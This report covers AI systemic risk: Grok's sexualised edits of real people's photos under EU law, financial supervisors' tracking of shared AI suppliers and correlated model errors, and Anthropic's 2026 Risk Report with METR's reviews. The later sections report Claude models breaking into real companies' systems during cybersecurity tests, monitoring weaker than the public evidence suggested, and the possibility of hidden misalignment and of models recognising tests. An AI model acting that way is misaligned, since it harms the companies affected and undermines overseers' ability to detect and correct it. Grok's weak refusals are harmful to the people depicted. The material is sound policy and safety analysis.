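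| Step | Where the company could intervene |
|---|---|
| Grok is able to edit photos of real people | Model |
| Grok seldom refuses to sexualise them | Model and its filters |
| Users can edit a stranger's photo with one click | Platform |
| Grok publishes the result as a reply | Platform |
| Other users see it and make their own | Platform |
| The image stays online after a complaint | Platform |

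xAI could easily have foreseen the misuse of image editing. By 2025, researchers had published studies of 20 websites and 29 apps that existed to undress people in photos.

It could have found the weak refusals by testing. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. One estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million. But a test that only asked Grok to remove clothes would have missed much of the problem. In the Delft data, 60 per cent of the abusive conversations included a request for more revealing clothing, 20 per cent for a change of pose or angle, and 15 per cent for a change of material, such as making it transparent. Any of these requests could be harmless in a fashion catalogue, so a tester has to judge the photo, the request and the result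 together.

Testing the model alone would not have covered the one-click feature or the public replies. In a private chat window, the same model would refuse just as rarely, but users would have to find their own audience for the pictures. X designed both features, so it could have asked before launch what would happen when someone used them on a stranger's photo.

The imitation was foreseeable, because everyone who saw an image could also see the request that had produced it, and users coached one another on what to ask. Its scale probably wasn't foreseeable, but X could have noticed the surge quickly. On 6 January, its head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images. X introduced its first restriction two days later. A trigger point based on the number of images that a filter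 marked as sexual would probably have been reached sooner.

Later, a few persistent users were responsible for much of the abuse. In the Delft data, nine accounts produced a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users produced 56 per cent. Acting against those accounts might have prevented many of the images without changing the model.

X also had reason to expect that complaints would not work. In a 2024 study that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported test images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images they reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those they reported for copyright infringement.

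The pathway may also include a feedback loop. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that xAI trains Grok on abusive images that Grok had already generated. If this is true, removing an image from X would not undo its effect on later versions of the model.

### Investigations and lawsuits

The EU opened its case on 26 January. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission set no public deadline (CADE Project, *Commission expands DSA investigation into X to cover Grok integration*).

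The investigation was still open on 3 December, which is slow for the victims, though investigations under this law normally take this long. On the same day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for breaking transparency rules and came before the surge in images, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026).

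The UK media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. Ofcom can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom warned X again in October, but about hate and terrorist content.

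India, Malaysia and the United States also started investigations in January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

Meanwhile, the images kept appearing. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that Wired magazine found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June. It adds that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, estimated Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in a stock market filing. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found Grok still generating banned content in September.

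Courts now have to decide who is responsible. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while facing lawsuits that blame xAI itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In September, an abuse survivor sued over images that Grok had allegedly made from photos of her. Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). xAI attributes the harm to the user's request, while the survivor attributes it to the company's product. Both contributed, but suing one user doesn't prevent others from using Grok in the same way.

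### How two EU laws divide the case

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online services. It places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. These services must assess systemic risks every year, and also before they introduce a function that could critically change those risks. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

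The DSA lists systemic risks in four groups instead of defining the term:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

The Grok images clearly belong on this list, yet Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That argument is hard to dispute for the Grok account that replies inside X.

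An annual report could not have caught a surge that took days, so the duty to assess new functions in advance matters more here. The company first has to decide whether a function is important enough to require an assessment, and X may argue that one-click editing was a small addition to an existing tool. The European Commission's other cases suggest that it will examine the design closely. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok failed to assess how its recommendation system could create or worsen harm. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission faults Meta for failing to learn from experience over four annual reports.

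The AI Act deals with the model. Its Code of Practice lists non-consensual sexual images only as an example of a risk to consider, so xAI would not have to model this pathway unless it judged the risk to be systemic. It could argue that the risk is not systemic because much weaker models can also undress people in photos. The surge also came before the Commission could enforce these duties.

The two laws could also leave a gap. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, regulators should presume that an AI model used by a very large platform meets the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. xAI could therefore point to X's risk assessments, even though they left Grok out.

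The Commission's case concerns Grok's functions inside X, not its separate app and website. The DSA can apply directly to a chatbot with enough users. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December, applies whether or not a tool poses a systemic risk. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones.

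### The argument that platform law does better

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the older DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. They judge whether a risk is systemic by its scale, its collective harm, how hard it is to reverse and how far it can spread through connected systems. They distinguish four levels at which such risks arise:

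1. One widely used model fails.
2. Several models fail in the same way at the same time.
3. A model and a large platform amplify each other's effects.
4. A government, police force or financial institution builds a model into its work.

A later version of the paper uses the Grok images as an example of the third level. The DSA addresses harm that spreads "horizontally" among users, while the AI Act addresses harm that spreads "vertically" from a model into products. The Grok images spread mainly among users, so the AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits them badly.

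The original paper tests the DSA and the AI Act on five examples of possible systemic risks: terrorist misuse, large-scale discrimination, false statements by AI ("hallucinations"), cyber threats and environmental harm. Terrorist misuse counts under both laws. The DSA explicitly mentions discrimination. Whether discrimination also counts under the AI Act depends on whether more advanced models are more biased. The evidence is mixed, but Hacker and colleagues conclude that it does count. They also think environmental harm counts under the AI Act, because the most advanced models use far more energy and water.

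The difference is clearest for hallucinations. Newer models generally make fewer false statements, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models. The overall risk from those models might still be greater if people believe them more readily. For a systemic risk under the DSA, it is enough that false statements on a very large platform could harm elections or people's rights.

Much depends on what "specific" means. If a whole category of risk must be new to advanced models, the Grok images don't qualify, because older tools made similar ones. If the risk only has to be much greater with advanced models, the answer depends on whether Grok's abilities added much to the harm or whether most of it came from Grok's place inside X. If the ability merely has to be present in advanced models, making images might be enough. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but think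 the second reading, which compares levels of risk, is the correct reading of the law.

The argument about the wording is persuasive. But a better list of risks did not make X assess Grok, and the DSA's strictest duties don't apply to a model that no very large platform uses.

### The case for a narrower definition

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code take the opposite view of the AI Act. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's final text, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition, so they wanted to confine the duties to frontier risks. These duties are demanding, and the preamble requires them to be proportionate and states that other EU laws complement them.

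The Grok case partly supports this view. Most steps in the pathway were choices about the platform, and a provider can test what its model does much more easily than it can predict how millions of people will behave on a social network. If the ability to make such images were enough to trigger the full duties, many makers of ordinary image generators would have to meet them, and the AI Office would have less time for dangers that only a few models pose.

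But the argument doesn't cover Grok's weak refusals. These come from the model and its filters, and they were still a problem in the private app, where there was no audience to imitate. A law that leaves the images to platform regulators needs another rule for how the model refuses requests, which may be the best reason for the new ban.

Hacker and colleagues suggest separating two decisions that the AI Act combines. The law could recognise a risk as systemic whichever model causes it, and then limit the heaviest duties by computing power, capability, release date or company size for openly practical reasons. xAI could then no longer argue that the images weren't a systemic risk on the grounds that older models could make them too, though it might still argue that the model that made them fell below the limit.

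## How financial authorities monitor dependence on a few AI suppliers

Most of the analyses so far started with a model or its training data and followed the harm outwards. Financial authorities start with the banks, insurers and funds they supervise and look up the supply chain. They are concerned that many firms may rely on one model that stops working, or on several models that make the same mistake at the same time. This is systemic risk in the financial sense, in which the parts of a system fail together, and it can arise even if no model has dangerous abilities.

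### The Financial Stability Board's list

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) covers four main vulnerabilities:

- dependence on outside suppliers, especially when there are only a few of them;
- market correlations, where firms' AI systems lead them to trade or lend in the same way;
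- cyber risks;
- model risk, data quality and governance, which includes relying on outputs that nobody can explain.

It also covers AI-driven fraud and disinformation, and "misaligned" systems that don't keep to the standards their developers or users intended. The FSB acknowledges that it is still hard to name specific indicators for misaligned systems.

In early 2025, the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collect data on how far firms have adopted AI, mostly through questionnaires, but they find AI-related vulnerabilities much harder to monitor. Only a few collect data on market correlations. Fewer than half gather data every year and none do so more often, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

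Survey answers are also hard to compare. When banks modify another company's model, some report the result as a third-party model and others as their own. Many surveys are voluntary, so the firms that reply may not be typical.

Public data can provide some information between surveys. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, has counted AI terms in investment funds' documents. These sources are cheap, but they don't show whether a bank could keep operating without its AI supplier.

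### Indicators of dependence

The FSB's case study covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It divides the supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. The table lists some of the indicators the case study proposes for suppliers, and the last row lists those for market correlations.

| What an authority wants to know | Examples of indicators |
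|---|---|
| How much firms depend on outsiders | Share of AI applications that third parties supply; share that use pre-trained models; incidents at AI suppliers |
| Whether a failure would stop something essential | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in firms' recovery plans |
| How many services share a supplier | Number of critical services that rely on one supplier or a connected group; market shares; exposure to services from particular countries |
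| Whether firms could switch | Cost and performance of rival services; cost and time of switching |
| Whether the whole system is exposed | Number of systemically important firms, and share of the sector's assets, with critical operations that rely on outside AI |
| Whether firms might act alike | Number of firms using each model or source of training data; links between AI use and price swings; how much the AI decides without a human |

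The last row contains only proxies. The FSB says direct measures, such as stress tests or a measure of how AI models interact, are not available.

A register of suppliers can miss a shared dependence. Suppose one bank buys fraud detection from company A, a second buys credit scoring from company B and a third buys a customer service tool from company C. The registers show three suppliers, but if all three companies run their products on the same model, a fault in that model reaches all three banks. The FSB wants firms to ask their suppliers about such links, but it calls this one of the most difficult areas to assess. Banks also use pre-trained models and open-source libraries without a formal contract, so they may have no supplier to ask.

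### What the surveys have measured

Some of the best public data comes from surveys of firms that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran in 2022 and 2024. The FSB summarises the results.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that third parties implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Share of the three most common model suppliers among those that firms named | 18% | 44% |
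| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | – | About 75% |

The rise from 18 to 44 per cent suggests rapid concentration, but these figures are shares of the suppliers that firms named and do not account for spending or the importance of the work. The supplier of a tool for drafting emails counts as much as the supplier of a fraud detection system.

Firms rated about 16 per cent of the third-party uses as highly material. Since third parties implemented a third of all uses, roughly 5 per cent of AI uses were both highly material and implemented by third parties. This is reassuring, although the firms rated materiality themselves and the figures are two years old.

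Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, found in its 2024 survey that over 90 per cent of the firms using AI had generative chatbots from AI companies. Many smaller Swiss institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI applications.

European Central Bank research published on 18 November 2026 found that firms could share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. A fault in one model could disrupt lending at one bank and fraud detection at another. An authority that sorted its survey results by task would probably not connect the two disruptions.

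### Concentration: one failure reaches many firms

Concentration makes failures happen together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose 30 banks each use an AI service that fails on 1 per cent of days. If every bank has its own supplier and the failures are independent, the chance that ten banks lose the service on the same day is practically zero. If three suppliers serve ten banks each, at least ten banks lose it on about 3 per cent of days. In both cases, an average of 0.3 banks are without the service on a given day, and an authority that looked at each bank separately would see no difference.

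Customers can also lose access to a supplier's models for legal reasons. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, the US government used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's other models would stay available.

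The order applied only to foreigners, but American customers lost access to the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

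*Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, a former central banker, compared the situation with the links between banks before the 2008 crisis. Carney blamed over-reliance on certain models, not any one company. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European leaders were also alarmed.

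None of these accounts measures the effect on financial firms. It was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few banks could have built anything essential on it. Anthropic's older models also kept working. The same order against a model that banks had used for a year would have been much harder for them to handle.

The withdrawal still shows what some indicators would miss. A bank that used Fable 5 through two cloud companies as a precaution would have lost access through both. The FSB's list includes exposure to services from particular countries, which would have shown the risk to a bank in Frankfurt, but a bank in New York would have had little reason to worry about a US export rule.

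Customers also got back a slightly different service. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks some requests and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but admits that the filter also catches more harmless coding requests than before. A bank that had tested its software with Fable 5 would therefore have had to test it again. An indicator that recorded only whether the service was running would have shown the problem as resolved.

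### Correlation: different models make the same mistake

Using several suppliers protects firms against a shared mistake only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested for shared mistakes using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

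| Collection | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement if they chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The comparison covers only wrong answers because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. When both models were wrong, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.87 per cent of such cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

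Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, sharing a company added 2.2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5 points. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 points and the same difference in accuracy added about 5.

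If ten banks each buy the best model they can find, each from a different company, their mistakes may still be more alike than a supervisor would expect from counting suppliers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models to score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen interviewees at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so this figure doesn't measure unfairness. But a borrower who applies to 20 lenders could be refused by all of them through the same mechanism.

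The simulation also gives a reason not to force firms to use different models. When each firm was limited to one vacancy, firms hired the best applicants most reliably by using the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who got jobs also tended to get ones they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

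### How much of the agreement is a real dependence

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Independent models can agree more often when some questions are harder than others. Suppose two independent models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If all questions are equally hard, the models will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of them. If instead both always answer half of the questions correctly and get 60 per cent of the rest right, their average is still 80 per cent, but they will match on 76 per cent of questions without influencing each other.

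Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out correct answers, but they acknowledge a similar one, which is that some wrong answers are more common than others. If one of three wrong answers accounts for 70 per cent of mistakes and the others for 15 per cent each, two independent models would agree 53.5 per cent of the time when both are wrong, not far below the 60 per cent on HELM.

For a supervisor, the cause of a shared mistake matters less than the result, since banks that make the same mistake lose money together whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the cause. Switching to a different model might help if the models share a flaw because of their training, but if the question itself is misleading, the new model would probably make the same mistake, and so might a human.

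*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is closer to financial work because it tests forecasts. It compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and finds that their errors have correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they move together perfectly. These correlations prove little by themselves, because each error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If half of the events happened, the errors of two forecasters who each picked percentages at random would have a correlation of 0.75.

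None of these experiments observed real lending or trading. The FSB says there is still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets. It cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT for an outage to have a noticeable effect, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes them trade in the same direction.

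A supervisor could get better evidence by giving several banks the same few hundred invented loan applications and comparing the decisions. This would measure the banks' whole process, including any human checks, and the supervisor could repeat it whenever a widely used model changed.

### When AI systems react to one another

Correlated models can fail together without interacting, and AI systems that do interact can cause harm even if each one works as intended. For example, ten trading agents might each have a sensible rule to sell when a price falls by 2 per cent. If one agent's sale lowers the price by that much, another sells, and the fall continues. A developer who tested any of these agents alone would find nothing wrong.

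Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, study such effects in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They call the effects emergent because nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of a single component, and they develop two scenarios. In the first, AI agents trade energy on an electricity grid. The agents may follow one another into volatile trading, as in the example above. They may also keep prices high without agreeing to, react to one another in chaotic ways, or develop their own means of communication. In the second, which concerns social welfare, several systems interact and people end up being scored, although nobody set out to build a scoring system.

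The evidence for these scenarios is indirect. Darius and colleagues drew on existing research, including experiments on individual risks, and call their method exploratory. They wanted to identify and classify risks, so the scenarios show what might happen but not how likely it is. They say research on the subject is just beginning.

An authority could still use the scenarios to decide what to record. For the trading agents, it would want to know how many firms let AI trade without approval and how far prices must fall before those systems sell. The FSB already proposes collecting information on how autonomous AI is in important markets. Information on the selling rules would be more useful, but firms may consider them trade secrets, and an agent built on a language model may not have a fixed rule to report.

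### The argument that competition makes the danger small

The FSB's own work contains good arguments that these worries are exaggerated. Financial firms have been cautious with generative AI and seem to use it little for critical tasks. They also have alternatives, as 6 of the top 25 models on a popular leaderboard had open-source licences in July 2025. A bank can run a model with published weights on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. Lower fixed costs usually attract competitors, and newer "reasoning" models need less up-front investment in training because developers typically build them on existing language models, though they cost more to run.

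The June withdrawal partly supports this view, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to other companies. Switching might take an afternoon for a chatbot that summarises documents.

For more important uses, the time needed to switch suppliers is a better indicator of dependence than the number of rivals, because a bank that needs three months to test a new credit model can't replace one during a 19-day suspension. The large technology companies also sell chips, cloud services and models together, sometimes on terms that discourage customers from using other suppliers. However, the FSB warns that a firm with too many suppliers may find its systems hard to manage.

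Competition also protects better against outages than against shared mistakes. The 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were open, the kind that let a bank avoid depending on one supplier, yet they still tended to choose the same wrong answers. The argument is therefore convincing for today's mostly minor uses and for the risk of a supplier disappearing, but much weaker for correlated mistakes, which could become more common as models improve.

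### What supervisors can require and what they can't see

Unlike most organisations that try to trace AI risks, financial supervisors already have legal powers over the firms that use the models. They can demand registers, examine how a bank tests its software and combine the results across a country. More than a third of the supervisors in the FSB's survey already had firms report to them on AI, though usually on an ad hoc basis.

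Financial authorities have little information about the models themselves. Their surveys generally leave out AI suppliers, many of which fall outside financial regulation. A supervisor may learn that 40 banks use a model without learning that its developer has just changed the training data. The EU's Code, meanwhile, allows the model's provider to remain unaware of much of what its customers do. The FSB suggests that financial authorities share information with authorities outside finance. A good first step would be to share a count of the banks that rely on each model for critical work, so that an AI regulator could see how far a flaw could spread.

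The FSB's later work has focused on what firms should do. On 10 June 2026, two days before the export order, it proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes. One is for firms to manage concentration in their AI supply chains and plan how to keep operating if a supplier fails. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* notes that the FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard, so they add no new reporting duty.

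In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the most immediate concern for the financial system. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, he also used the letter to ask firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once or in shared technology.

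Authorities could ask every large bank which services would stop if a particular AI model were unavailable for 19 days, what would replace them, and how long the change would take. If most of the banks named the same replacement, the authorities would have found another shared dependence that a register of current suppliers doesn't show.

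## A developer's own risk report and its outside review

AI developers have information about their models that financial supervisors lack, and some now publish their own analysis of how those models could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the company's models as of 15 July. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of the report that autumn.

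### Four risks and their thresholds

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, meaning harms large enough to threaten human existence or the stability of global systems. Every report must cover at least four risks. The last column of the table draws on two summaries of the August report: The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

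| Risk | Threshold in the policy | Anthropic's conclusion for July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Models with wide access could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Risk low, up from "very low" in February |
| Automated research and development | Models could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or they help to double the pace of AI progress | Risk low, threshold not met |
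| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Models significantly help people with basic technical training | Risk low |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Models can stand in for scarce experts | Threshold not met, though models may help significantly |

Anthropic changed two of the thresholds before the August report. The earlier threshold for new kinds of weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker. Anthropic's models might have met it, since the company concedes in the report that they may already help significantly. A reader who compares only the conclusions of successive reports could miss a change like this.

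Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and become three times as efficient with it, so that effective computing grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace, because research also depends on things like the supply of chips.

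SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the pace had not yet doubled but was less confident of this than before. Claude already wrote a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, and Anthropic's clearest tests were saturated.

For each risk, the policy requires Anthropic to set out its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also report cases where it departed from the practices it described last time. Mowshowitz (2026) lists several such disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including one about a production training run in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

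### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

Anthropic makes seven claims, three of which concern the models' aims. It argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment across all settings is very unlikely, and that severe hidden misalignment confined to some settings would also do little harm. Two more are about safeguards, which the company thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. The last two are that its list of threats is good enough and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned. Anthropic then assesses specific pathways separately.

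Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment across all settings is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It says two of these reasons make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent.

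A hypothetical calculation shows how much it matters whether the reasons are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of the four reasons, taken alone, divides those odds by four. If the reasons are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4 per cent. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave in tests as they do in real use, they count as only one reason, and the probability is 20 per cent.

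Anthropic names four ways its argument could fail. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Misalignment that appears only in certain settings might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The list is useful because critics can check each point against new evidence, but Anthropic gives no number for any point that would change the rating.

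### New information about old models

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web. Raising the rating anyway seems right, because incidents a company missed are evidence about how well it can detect such behaviour.

Anthropic had also learned of those incidents very recently. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) in the US Congress says that Anthropic started searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and eight days after the date the report describes. Casar's office doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

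Preparing for outside review helped Anthropic find another incident it had missed. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff identified a January break-in only in August, after they had begun gathering records to share with METR. They then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

The August report also corrects the February one. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models. A later search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the safety tests, and found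 no clearly concerning misuse.

In February, Anthropic had not considered that harm could start on these platforms. It has now changed its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. The contractors are part of the supply chain because developers use the contractors' ratings to train models. Anthropic's error was therefore to omit a pathway, which better testing of the models would not have revealed.

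### How old the analysis was at each stage

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the state assessed |
|---|---|---|
| State of the models that the report assesses | 15 July | 0 |
| Anthropic publishes the report | 14 August | 30 |
| METR reviews the misalignment section | 20 October | 97 |
| METR reviews the research and development section | 5 November | 113 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | 109 to 138 |

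Anthropic's policy lets a risk report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the company used all 30 days. Mowshowitz complains that a month is now a long time in AI. It is still an improvement on the pilot report, for which Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and finished 67 days later, on 26 October.

The outside review took longer than the report itself. METR published its misalignment review 67 days after the report. Customers and officials then had both documents for between 12 and 41 days before Anthropic released a new model that neither covered.

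The policy requires a new report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. A new model does not by itself require a new report, but in two situations Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a single model:

- It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model it uses internally could pose misalignment or automation risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

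Both conditions depend on the company's own judgement of what is "significantly" more. The August report also raised the threshold for a separate analysis of the next model because it covers Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A new product that is much more capable than Mythos 5 but only slightly more capable than Model 2 might not need one. That is reasonable if Anthropic examined Model 2 thoroughly, but The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not had all the tests the company runs before a release.

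### What METR found

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from the July models was low. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

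These two judgements are compatible, just as a doctor may think that a patient is probably healthy and also that the test would have missed the disease if it were there. But the second judgement matters more for a continuous analysis, because a method that can't detect a rise in risk will keep giving a result of "low" after the risk has risen.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples the company withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing it.

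The outside reviewers did a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

METR had much better access for the other review. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", which seems to mean the threshold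 for automated research.

If so, the disagreement can affect whether outside review is compulsory. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed that threshold and leaves out so much that a reader can't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also demand a review but had not done so when the report came out. The August reviews were therefore voluntary, and whether the next ones will be depends on how Anthropic interprets an uncertain threshold.

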